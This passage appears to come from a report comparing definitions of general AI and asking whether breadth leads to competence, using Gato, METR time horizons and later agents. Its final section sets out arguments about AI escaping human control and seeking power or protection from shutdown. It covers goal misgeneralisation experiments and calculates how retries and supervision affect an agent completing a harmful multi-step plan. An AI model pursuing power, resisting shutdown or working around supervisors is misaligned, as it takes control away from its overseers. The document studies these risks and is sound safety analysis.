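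| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

(Claude Code and OpenCode are software that lets a model use files and run programs.)

The leading models did far better than the average student and almost as well as the best one. The row for the best student combines different people, chosen afterwards for their high scores in each game, so it overstates what any one person could do across all 20. The students also weren't allowed to write code, whereas Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the rules in a game about predicting a machine's outputs. The two students with the best scores in that game had stopped testing the machine by their last attempt, so boredom may explain part of the gap.

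These results support Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. With no memory between attempts, Claude Opus 5 couldn't improve from one to the next, yet its best attempts still beat the average student's. It presumably did this by reasoning well within each attempt and drawing on what it already knew. A high score in an unfamiliar game is therefore weak evidence of learning unless we also know where the player started. Among the models tested in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most.

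*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* studies a case closer to Gato's, because its model is a small network pretrained on recordings of other games. The researchers identified 69 rules in 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. They counted how many times the network had to see a rule's effect before it could predict that effect with at least 80% accuracy from then on.

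| Network | Accuracy over all occurrences | Rules learned reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, keeps learning | 69% | 81% |
| No pretraining, keeps learning | 35% | 49% |
| Pretrained, weights frozen | 18% | 14% |

Pretraining on other games was very useful, but mainly when the network could keep learning. The frozen network is most like Gato, which gained little from demonstrations of new tasks in its prompt.

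The network that kept learning did so slowly. It correctly predicted only about 4% of a rule's effects before seeing the rule in action, and half of the rules it mastered took up to about 80 examples. A person would probably understand the rotating tile after two or three.

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people, so it measures part of what Chollet's formula includes. The high scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 therefore reflect how little experience they needed as well as their final skill. But the action count covers only experience gained in the new game, not the priors a model brings from training on much of the internet, which nobody knows how to quantify.

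### Separate axes for performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems by performance and generality in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). A system is "Emerging" if it performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. It is "narrow" if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

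A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be Superhuman at some of them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI and listed no system as a Competent AGI. This was partly a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but don't think it is enough if the answers are unreliable.

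Gato doesn't appear in Morris and colleagues' grid. Its performance is roughly Emerging, with exceptions in both directions. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, but almost any adult can hold a better conversation. It's harder to decide whether Gato belongs in the general column. According to Morris and colleagues, we can show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Such tasks are easy to find for Gato, which couldn't reliably give true answers or describe a picture. It also had trouble learning new skills without fine-tuning.

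The remaining category is "Emerging Narrow AI", whose examples include SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. Gato fits poorly there because its collection of tasks is hardly "clearly scoped", but the grid has nothing between narrow and general.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define five levels of generality, based on the number and diversity of the tasks an agent has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. A five-level scale could instead put Gato somewhere in the middle, though many of its 604 tasks still wouldn't count because it hasn't mastered them.

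Gato's placement is also uncertain because Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must perform, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Gato might pass as an Emerging AGI if the tasks were mainly simple games and instructions in a grid world, but it would fail almost all of the things people do at work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the Levels framework and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, which would remove some of this uncertainty.

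Robot policies fare worse than Gato because physical skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to count as general. Morris and colleagues accept that physical skill makes a system more general, but their definition requires a wide range of non-physical tasks. A policy that could do every household chore and nothing else would therefore still be narrow.

### Matching a well-educated adult

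For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, an AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI:

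AGI score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀) / 10

where each a is the percentage achieved on one ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Nobody has published a score for Gato, but it would almost certainly be lower than GPT-4's. Motor skills don't count, so Gato would get no points directly for stacking blocks or controlling simulated bodies. It might get a few points for vision from its image captions, and some for speed from its game play. It would get few points elsewhere, because its factual knowledge is unreliable and its context is very short. Hundreds of Gato's tasks would hardly affect the score, because they draw on the same few abilities.

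This verdict is plausible as an assessment of how close Gato is to human thinking. It is less convincing as a description of Gato's breadth, because people ordinarily expect a capable adult to be able to work with their hands. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out manual skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators.

Because this score is an average, it doesn't show how uneven a system's abilities are. GPT-5's 57% included full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten ability scores and takes the tenth root, would have given it zero overall. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average that accounts for the balance between abilities.

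### Generality in European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. This definition requires both breadth and competence but sets no minimum level for either.

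According to one of the Act's introductory recitals, models with at least a billion parameters (weights), trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general and competent. Gato has 1.18 billion weights and was trained largely by predicting the next token in recorded data, so it arguably just qualifies despite its modest skill.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 point the other way. Their indicative test is that a model used more than 10²³ operations in training and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per weight per token. For Gato this gives 6 × 1.18 billion × 524 billion, or about 3.7 × 10²¹, roughly a twenty-seventh of the threshold. Gato can produce text but isn't large enough. (As a research project that DeepMind never sold, it would probably escape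 the Act's duties anyway.)

Under the guidelines, a model made for playing chess or video games falls outside the definition even if its training exceeds the threshold, because it can't produce text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech produces text but also falls outside it, because its range of tasks is narrow.

The definition gives somewhat arbitrary results for weak generalists. NitroGen outputs only controller inputs, so it would probably fall outside the definition even though it was trained on more than 1,000 games. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text and builds on a Gemini model that can also hold a conversation, so it has a much better claim to be general-purpose. A robot policy that outputs only motor commands doesn't meet the output requirement, but a world-action model that can still generate video from text might, even if it were no better at housework.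 The test is still practical for regulators, because counting operations and checking output formats is much easier than deciding whether an agent is competent at hundreds of tasks.

### Four systems compared

The table applies each definition to Gato, SIMA 2, Generalist's robot policy GEN-1.5 and the language model GPT-6 Astra. Most of the verdicts are our estimates because nobody has run the necessary tests.

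| Definition | Gato | SIMA 2 | GEN-1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very low | Low, but above Gato | Very low | Probably the highest of the four |
| Even success up to a level of difficulty | Probably low | Unclear | Unclear, mostly short tasks tested | Uneven on robots, unclear elsewhere |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Low | Moderate, improves by practising a new game | Promising for short physical tasks | High in new games, priors unknown |
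| Levels of performance and generality | Emerging, probably narrow | Borderline, relies on Gemini's other abilities | Narrow | General, at least Emerging |
| Match with a well-educated adult | Almost certainly below 27% | Probably close to its Gemini base model | Very low | Probably above GPT-5's 57% |
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | No, too little computing power | Probably yes, through Gemini | Probably no | Yes |

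Some of the disagreements between the rows are about what "general" means. Two people could agree about every score Gato has achieved and still disagree about whether it is general, because one cares about how many tasks it can attempt and the other about how quickly it learns new ones. No experiment would settle their argument. Similarly, GEN-1.5 places low because Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. chose to define general intelligence without physical skill, not because they dispute its success rates.

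Even a precise definition can leave questions about its meaning open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition based on a well-educated adult highly for stating exactly whom it compares AI with. But it notes that the definition doesn't make clear whether a system must act on its own or need only perform well when prompted. This matters for GPT-6 Astra, which can answer a great many questions but does much better as an agent with some software than with others.

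Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. One is how much GEN-1.5's learning from a single demonstration depends on similar tasks in its pretraining data. If Generalist removed every recording of opening jars from that data and the robot could still learn to open one from a single demonstration, the company's claim that it learns new skills would be much stronger. Similarly, running *Learn2Play Bench* without memory between attempts, as the researchers did with Claude Opus 5, would help show how much of GPT-6 Astra's score comes from learning.

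Gato was tested on four held-out tasks, too few to tell whether training on more tasks makes a network learn new ones faster. A few hundred from many domains could have settled the question. If broader training does speed up learning, definitions of generality that count tasks would often agree with those that measure learning, and the choice between them would matter much less.

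## Whether breadth is a stage on the way to competence

When DeepMind published Gato in May 2022, people argued about whether a system that does hundreds of tasks with modest skill was an early version of one that does them well, or a dead end. Few disputed its scores. More than four years later, we can check some of the predictions.

### The dispute in 2022

Reed and colleagues expected that scaling up and refining the same approach would produce a useful general-purpose agent. Larger versions of Gato had scored higher, and faster computer hardware would let a larger network control a robot in real time. They also thought breadth would help where data is scarce. Robot demonstrations are expensive, and laboratories usually have to collect new ones when they change their robot hardware. An agent that adapts to a new body from a few examples would save a lot of that work.

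Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's developers, went further in a Twitter reply to an opinion piece in The Next Web, which had compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games. He wrote: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of input and new sources of data, and that solving those problems would deliver AGI. He saw no need for philosophical work on symbols because he thought large networks could already create and manipulate them.

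This is a very broad definition of scale. If better memory and "innovative data" count, it's hard to think of an improvement that would have proved de Freitas wrong.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, rejected the argument in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. Gato and other models of the time mixed brilliant results with baffling errors. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue one. Critics of neural networks had described similar failures in 1988, and enormous increases in data and network size hadn't removed them. Marcus concluded that the field needed to rethink its methods and learn from how people reason and acquire language. He added that success on some problems doesn't guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest.

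Researchers at DeepMind disagreed about whether scaling would be enough. One of them, Murray Shanahan, wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," but saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation, according to *Deepmind*, The Decoder's article on the dispute.

People on AI safety forums argued over whether Gato was a reason to worry more. Some called it a "subhuman AGI" and began to expect human-level AI sooner. They reasoned that if a small, barely modified language-model design could handle hundreds of tasks, a carefully optimised one would do much more.

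Others replied that Gato had merely compressed many specialists into one network. One critic compared it to a cloud drive containing all the specialists, with a script to pick the right one. This critic thought the fair test was to fine-tune both Gato and the specialist closest to the new task, then compare the results. Still others thought people should have expected roughly this from past progress, so anyone alarmed by Gato should have been alarmed already.

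### The larger Gato that never appeared

Later in 2022, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in an interview that Gato could be scaled up massively and that the company was already doing so. The pseudonymous writer gwern transcribed the remark. Readers predicted the result in the forum discussion *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* One gave a 75% chance that the next Gato would have between 5 and 50 billion weights. Another expected 50 to 200 billion if it appeared within four months.

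DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a larger Gato, and cost is an unlikely reason. According to an estimate made soon after its release, Gato would have cost about $50,000 to train at Google's public prices, compared with more than $11 million for the language model PaLM.

Data was a bigger obstacle, because most of Gato's control recordings came from specialist agents that somebody had to train first. One forum writer gave 95% odds against a Gato 100 times larger for roughly this reason, and expected developers to find another way to get training data.

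That was a good prediction. Most later generalists, including SIMA 2, GEA and the vision-language-action models that control robots, start from a network pretrained on text and images, which are available in huge quantities without training specialist agents to produce them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepMind's researchers credited Gemini with a massive improvement in SIMA 2's performance. Robot models from the company Generalist are a partial exception, since they learn mostly from recordings of people's hands.

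A later commenter in the forum discussion was confident that Gemini would be the scaled-up Gato. This was loosely true, because Gemini is a large, broad model that DeepMind later trained to play games as SIMA 2. But Gato learned language and control together, while SIMA 2 learned control after Gemini had learned language.

Reed and colleagues correctly predicted that general-purpose agents would become useful and that developers would fine-tune broad networks instead of training new ones from scratch. They were less accurate about how those agents would be built.

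Marcus has since claimed vindication in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*. He has a point if he means that developers would need more than larger networks and more data. But his argument from persistent errors has become much less convincing, because general-purpose models now learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as they play.

Even the argument about symbols has no clear winner. Models now often solve problems by writing and running programs, a kind of symbol manipulation that Marcus had long recommended combining with neural networks. De Freitas could reply that the networks learned to write the programs themselves, much as he predicted.

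### From two seconds to 27 hours

Language models are the best example of a broad, weak system becoming a strong one. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could attempt almost any task that can be written as text, including translation, arithmetic and computer code, but did much of it badly. Later models remained as broad and became far more competent.

One of Gato's developers hoped that agents would follow a similar path. In a 2022 interview, he noted that AI had mastered Go, chess and StarCraft one at a time, and suggested that the next step might be 20% performance across all tasks. He didn't mind the low score because researchers could measure progress from it.

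METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has tracked how AI models have improved on tasks that mostly involve software. It first measures how long each task takes skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's *time horizon* is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

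| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Best public model | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours |
| Best public model | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last figure is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. It used new, harder tasks, so the apparent slowdown between the last two rows is weak evidence of a real one.

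Individual rows are less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

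A long time horizon also doesn't imply reliability. METR's method amounts to fitting a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an H of 14.5 hours but succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour, which gives a b of about 0.53. Its chance of completing a four-hour task was then about 66%. Taken literally, the curve would put 99% success at tasks that take a person about nine seconds. Nobody should trust the curve that far out, but it shows how much competence a 50% threshold can leave to be gained.

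The history of language models is nevertheless strong evidence that breadth can come before competence, though it doesn't establish that this is the usual order. In chess and Go, competence came first. We also remember GPT-2 as an early stage because its successors did well, while MultiModel, which attempted eight tasks in 2017, is mostly forgotten. A list of broad, weak systems compiled before anyone knew which would lead to competent ones would be better evidence than a list of the famous ones.

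### Where the gains came from

The numbers in the table could all be right even if breadth contributed little to the gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, to reinforcement learning. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A model that becomes good at programming because its developers give it a lot of programming practice looks more like a collection of specialists than a generalist that has matured.

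The uneven performance of current models fits this account. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the benefits seem to extend beyond tasks that can be checked automatically.

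Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole trend either. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looked back on arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. Instead, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Growth had sped up, but it was already exponential when developers relied mainly on pretraining.

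Physical control used to be the best example for sceptics who doubted that breadth leads to competence. In 2025, training on text and images alone hadn't taught Gemini to play SIMA 2's games. A year later, GPT-6 Astra outscored trained robot policies without robot-specific training for the test. The sceptics' argument is now much weaker, and it would be weaker still if we knew that Astra's general training had contained little about robots.

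### Does breadth cause competence?

"Breadth leads to competence" can mean at least three things, and the history of language models is compatible with all of them.

Breadth may directly cause competence, if practice at other tasks makes a network better at the target task. Researchers could test this by training two networks of the same size on the same amount of data from the target task, and training one of them on many other tasks as well. In 2022, one forum forecaster gave 70% odds that the next Gato would show a benefit in this kind of comparison on most of the tasks studied.

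A fair test also needs a network that gets the same amount of extra data from a few similar tasks. Otherwise, an improvement might come from more data instead of more variety. The experiment on predicting images in unfamiliar games made roughly this comparison, and variety helped. For GEA and Gato, the benefit of training on other domains varied widely between tasks. Breadth therefore seems to cause some competence, but mostly when the tasks have something in common.

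Even if breadth doesn't make a network good at a new task straight away, it could also let the network become good with far fewer examples. Testing this means measuring how much data the network needs to reach a fixed standard, such as 90% success.

Whether this saves anything overall depends on the number of tasks. If pretraining takes P hours of data, each task takes s hours from scratch, and each takes f hours with the pretrained network, then the generalist needs less data in total when

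number of tasks > P / (s − f)

Suppose P is 10,000, s is 100 and f is 1. The generalist breaks even after about 101 tasks. But if developers could fine-tune a specialist for a similar task with 20 hours of data, as the forum critic proposed, the generalist would need about 526 tasks to break even. Someone who downloads a pretrained network doesn't have to supply P, so the generalist is worthwhile from the first task.

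The evidence for this claim is much better. Gato, Newt and GEN-1 all learned some new tasks far better than networks trained from scratch did. These comparisons show that pretraining saves work on new tasks, but they show less clearly how broad the pretraining has to be.

Finally, breadth and competence might both result from scale, with neither causing the other. Developers made language models larger and trained them on more of the internet. The internet covers almost every subject, so the models became broad, and the extra size and data also made them better at each subject. Broad systems would then become competent even if breadth contributed nothing.

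To find out, researchers would hold the network's size and computing budget fixed and vary only the breadth of its training. They could train one large model on computer code alone and compare it on software tasks with a general model of the same size. The comparison of Gato with the Atari-only network was a small experiment of this kind, and the narrow network scored higher. A single result on Atari is weak evidence about language models, whose tasks have much more in common with one another.

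Scale and breadth are also hard to separate in practice. A developer who has used up the good data in one domain has to look for more in others, so larger training sets tend to be broader. Breadth might matter only because no narrow collection is large enough.

More efficient learning is the best-supported of these explanations so far. Direct transfer between related tasks does occur, but inconsistently. Scale probably accounts for much of the improvement in language models, but nobody can say how much without controlled experiments at that size.

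### How much warning a weak generalist gives

If breadth causes competence directly, a weak generalist is a fairly good early warning, because its scores should rise visibly as developers add tasks. Language models gave this kind of warning, with GPT-3 appearing almost five years before models could do hour-long software tasks.

Warning time gets shorter as progress speeds up. If an agent could do one-minute tasks and its time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight-hour tasks in about 32 months. At the older rate of doubling every 210 days, that would take a little over five years.

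If scale produces both breadth and competence, the number of tasks an agent can attempt is a poor predictor of future competence. Computing power, data and the change in scores as networks grow would be better predictors. Gato's weak performance in 2022 was little evidence of what a network trained with PaLM's computing power could do. A large system trained for one purpose could also become very capable without first being mediocre at many tasks.

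Easier training gives the least warning. A generalist could stay mediocre on average for years, with hardly any change in its published scores, while becoming steadily easier to train for any particular job. Somebody with a modest amount of data could then make it competent at one task within days. GEN-1.5, which improved considerably after five minutes of data per task, is a small-scale example.

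Evaluators could detect progress toward competence by fine-tuning each new generalist on the same held-out tasks and recording how many demonstrations it needs to reach 90% success. If that number fell from 1,000 to 10 while the zero-shot score stayed at 20%, the newer systems would be much closer to competence, but an ordinary benchmark would not show it.

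## Which dangers of general AI follow from breadth alone

The best-known argument that competent generalists would be dangerous is that a sufficiently capable general AI could permanently escape human control. Breadth alone doesn't satisfy most of the argument's premises, so a system like Gato could perform a very wide range of tasks without posing this threat. Other dangers, such as a household robot breaking things, require much less skill.

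### The argument about losing control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the main ideas. One is that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. The other is that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources or protection from shutdown, because these help with almost any goal.

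Richard Ngo made a similar case, which he called the second species argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argued that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals that conflict with ours by default. He concluded that humans could then lose control of their future to a more intelligent "species".

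*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out weaknesses in the comparison with other species. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

Carlsmith's own version concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would become feasible by 2070 and about a 5% chance that they would permanently disempower humanity by then, which implies a chance of roughly 8% if they do become feasible. A year later, Carlsmith raised the 5% estimate to more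 than 10%.

The table separates the premises and shows how far breadth satisfies each.

| Premise | What it requires | Does breadth supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ability | Skill at enough tasks to gain real power | Partly: the range, but not the skill |
| Planning | Choosing actions by predicting their consequences | No |
| Awareness of its situation | Knowledge of itself and the people around it, used in its plans | Partly, if the training data covers the real world |
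| Conflicting goals | Pursuing something people don't want | No, but new settings can expose wrong goals |
| Enough skill to prevail | Outdoing the people who try to stop it | No |

Planning doesn't require breadth. Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner because it learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, though it plays only board games and Atari. Gato is much broader but learned to predict a demonstrator's next action. Its fair results in Sokoban make it conceivable that the network still does some planning internally. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) regard it as an open question how much networks without an explicit planner plan internally.

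Whether a general system is aware of its own situation depends on the kind of breadth it has. Ngo and colleagues mean knowledge such as how people will respond to the system's behaviour and how they are likely to have trained it. Internet text contains a lot of this knowledge, and an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. Training on a thousand more video games would add very little of it. Gato trained on web text, but its frequent factual errors suggest that it had little reliable knowledge to use in a plan, even if it could plan.

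*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. People could instead develop a growing collection of AI services that together do everything a general AI would do. According to the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler sees agents as one class of product among these services, and agency as optional. The collection as a whole would then have the breadth, and no single system would have to satisfy every premise.

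Part of this picture now looks dated, because developers often train one broad network and then adapt it to each job. Carlsmith also objects that a well-coordinated set of specialists could act much like one general agent. But Gato supports Drexler's view in one respect, since it can do hundreds of tasks without any clear sign of long-term goals.

### When half of all attempts fail

Weak generalists might be safe because they fail so often. For example, if a harmful plan has ten steps and an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the plan about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

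This assumes that the agent gets only one try at each step. If it gets several, the formula is

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

where p is the success rate of a single try, k is the number of tries per step, and n is the number of steps. Five tries raise the chance of getting past one step from 50% to about 96.9%. The chance of completing all ten steps becomes about 73%.

The formula holds only if the agent notices every failure and can try again after each one. In practice, a failure may end the attempt because the agent overlooks it, breaks something it needs, or alerts a person who stops it. The table shows how much this matters.

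| Tries per step | No failure ends the attempt | One failure in ten does | Half of failures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 32% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 99% | 38% | 1.7% |

Retrying is often easy in software. An agent can work on a copy of a file, error messages reveal many mistakes, and several copies of the agent can work at once. Retrying is usually harder in physical work, because a robot can't undo breaking a glass and may not notice that it has dropped something. Some software actions, such as sending a payment, are also hard to reverse.

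Supervision makes retries less useful too. If a person catches only one in ten failures and stops the agent when they do, an agent with five tries per step becomes less than half as likely to finish. Carlsmith similarly argues that people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of less capable systems.

Retries don't help with steps an agent can never do. An agent that always succeeds at half of all possible steps and always fails at the rest also averages 50%. If ten steps are drawn at random from a large range, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of being able to do all ten, however many tries it gets.

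Gato would gain little from retries, because it remembers only a few seconds of an Atari game and doesn't learn from its mistakes. Newer agents built on language models can inspect a result and try something else, so a 50% success rate per step is poor evidence that they are safe when working on a computer.

### One strong skill among many weak ones

An agent with a low average score can still do very well at some tasks. Gato averaged only 31% of its experts' scores on Atari, yet it scored more than twice the human average in 11 games. A system with a similar strength in a dangerous subject could do serious harm even if it were poor at everything else.

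Carlsmith requires outstanding ability only at some powerful tasks, partly because even a specialised system could be very dangerous. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes lighter rules for narrow systems, with exceptions such as an expert virology system, even one that can't act on its own.

A broader system has more fields in which it could be dangerously good. If a system had an independent 1% chance of being dangerously good in each of 100 fields, it would have about a 63% chance of being dangerously good in at least one. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and strengths in different fields are unlikely to be independent. But a developer who trains a network on everything available is more likely to include dangerous subjects than one who selects data for folding boxes.

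Even in a generalist agent, the harm would come from competence in the dangerous field. Evaluators should therefore test risky fields separately and report the best results in each, since an average over hundreds of harmless tasks could hide them.

### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

A policy in a new situation may lose its skill, or it may stay skilful but pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Researchers call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

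In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but during training, running to the right had earned just as much as going for the coin and was probably easier to learn.

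Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It had apparently learned to look for the colour instead of the shape. A third agent trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned rewards only for opening chests, which took one key each. In mazes with more keys than chests, it collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

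To distinguish these failures from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what the agent did. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where τ is the sequence of situations and actions. p_agent is the probability of that sequence if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. p_device is its probability under policies that aren't optimised for a goal. Roughly, the behaviour has to look more like competent pursuit of something else than like aimless movement.

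Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) compared both kinds of failure in the same agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Doing nothing would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made its score worse.

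In a weak agent, loss of skill is usually easier to see than goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco and colleagues say that loss of skill risks only accidents. Goal misgeneralisation can become more dangerous as an agent improves. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge which results are desirable. If the second model is wrong, improving the first makes the agent better at achieving the wrong result.

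Broader training can prevent some of these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. But CoinRun's levels already varied in layout and obstacles, and that variety taught the agent to get through unfamiliar levels without teaching it to pursue the coin. The number of tasks an agent trains on is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned the intended goals.

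Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents collected apples while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. An agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included time without monsters, switched to apples.

In weak agents, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often leads to a loss of capability. The obstacle-course policies that kept running forward in a dodging game could be an example, since they repeated a habit that had worked before and also fell sooner. Shah and colleagues' provisional definition of capability suggests testing this by fine-tuning the policies. If a little fine-tuning made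 them good at dodging, they already had much of the skill and had used it for the wrong thing, but if they needed as much practice as a new network, they lacked the skill.

Gato has a related weakness that Reed and colleagues call "self-delusion". Gato uses its own recent actions as clues to which task it is performing, so if two tasks look alike and it begins the wrong one, its first actions can lead it to continue with that task. The demonstration that Gato normally receives at the start reduces the problem. This failure does follow from breadth, because a network trained on only one task can't begin the wrong one.

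### Trust and behaviour in the wrong place

Some harms require neither planning nor much skill. In their 2022 paper on Gato, Reed and colleagues warned that people might treat a robot as if it were human and trust it when it was malfunctioning. They also worried about misuse and about harms that well-meaning designers might not foresee. They considered the tools for reducing these harms underdeveloped and called for more research before anyone deployed generalist agents. They expected no immediate effect on society because DeepMind had not released Gato to users.

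Breadth probably makes misplaced trust more likely. People reasonably assume that someone who can complete an equation with blocks can also stack the blocks. GPT-6 Astra often completed such equations but almost never built a tower. A user who had seen only its successes could easily give it a job it couldn't do.

Misplaced trust could also have much larger consequences. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo lists three ways AIs might end up with too much power over people. One is that they gain it without aiming for it, for example because people hand it to them. An AI could gain power this way just by seeming useful enough in many roles, without having to deceive or defeat anyone, and its mistakes could then affect all of those roles.

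Reed and colleagues' example of a network using arcade fighting moves in the wrong setting remains hypothetical. The obstacle-course policies did fail in one kind of game because of a habit learned in another, but the only damage was a lost game. A robot that learned to pull hard on stuck drawers could break something if it did the same to a glass cabinet.

### Robots that finish the job unsafely

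Robot benchmarks usually record whether a policy completed its task, not what else it did along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two sets of simulated tasks and tested 24 robot policies. The checks covered things like hitting furniture too hard, moving other objects, and tilting or dropping the object being held. Each check applied only where it made sense. For example, the check for tilting didn't apply when a robot put a bottle in a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle.

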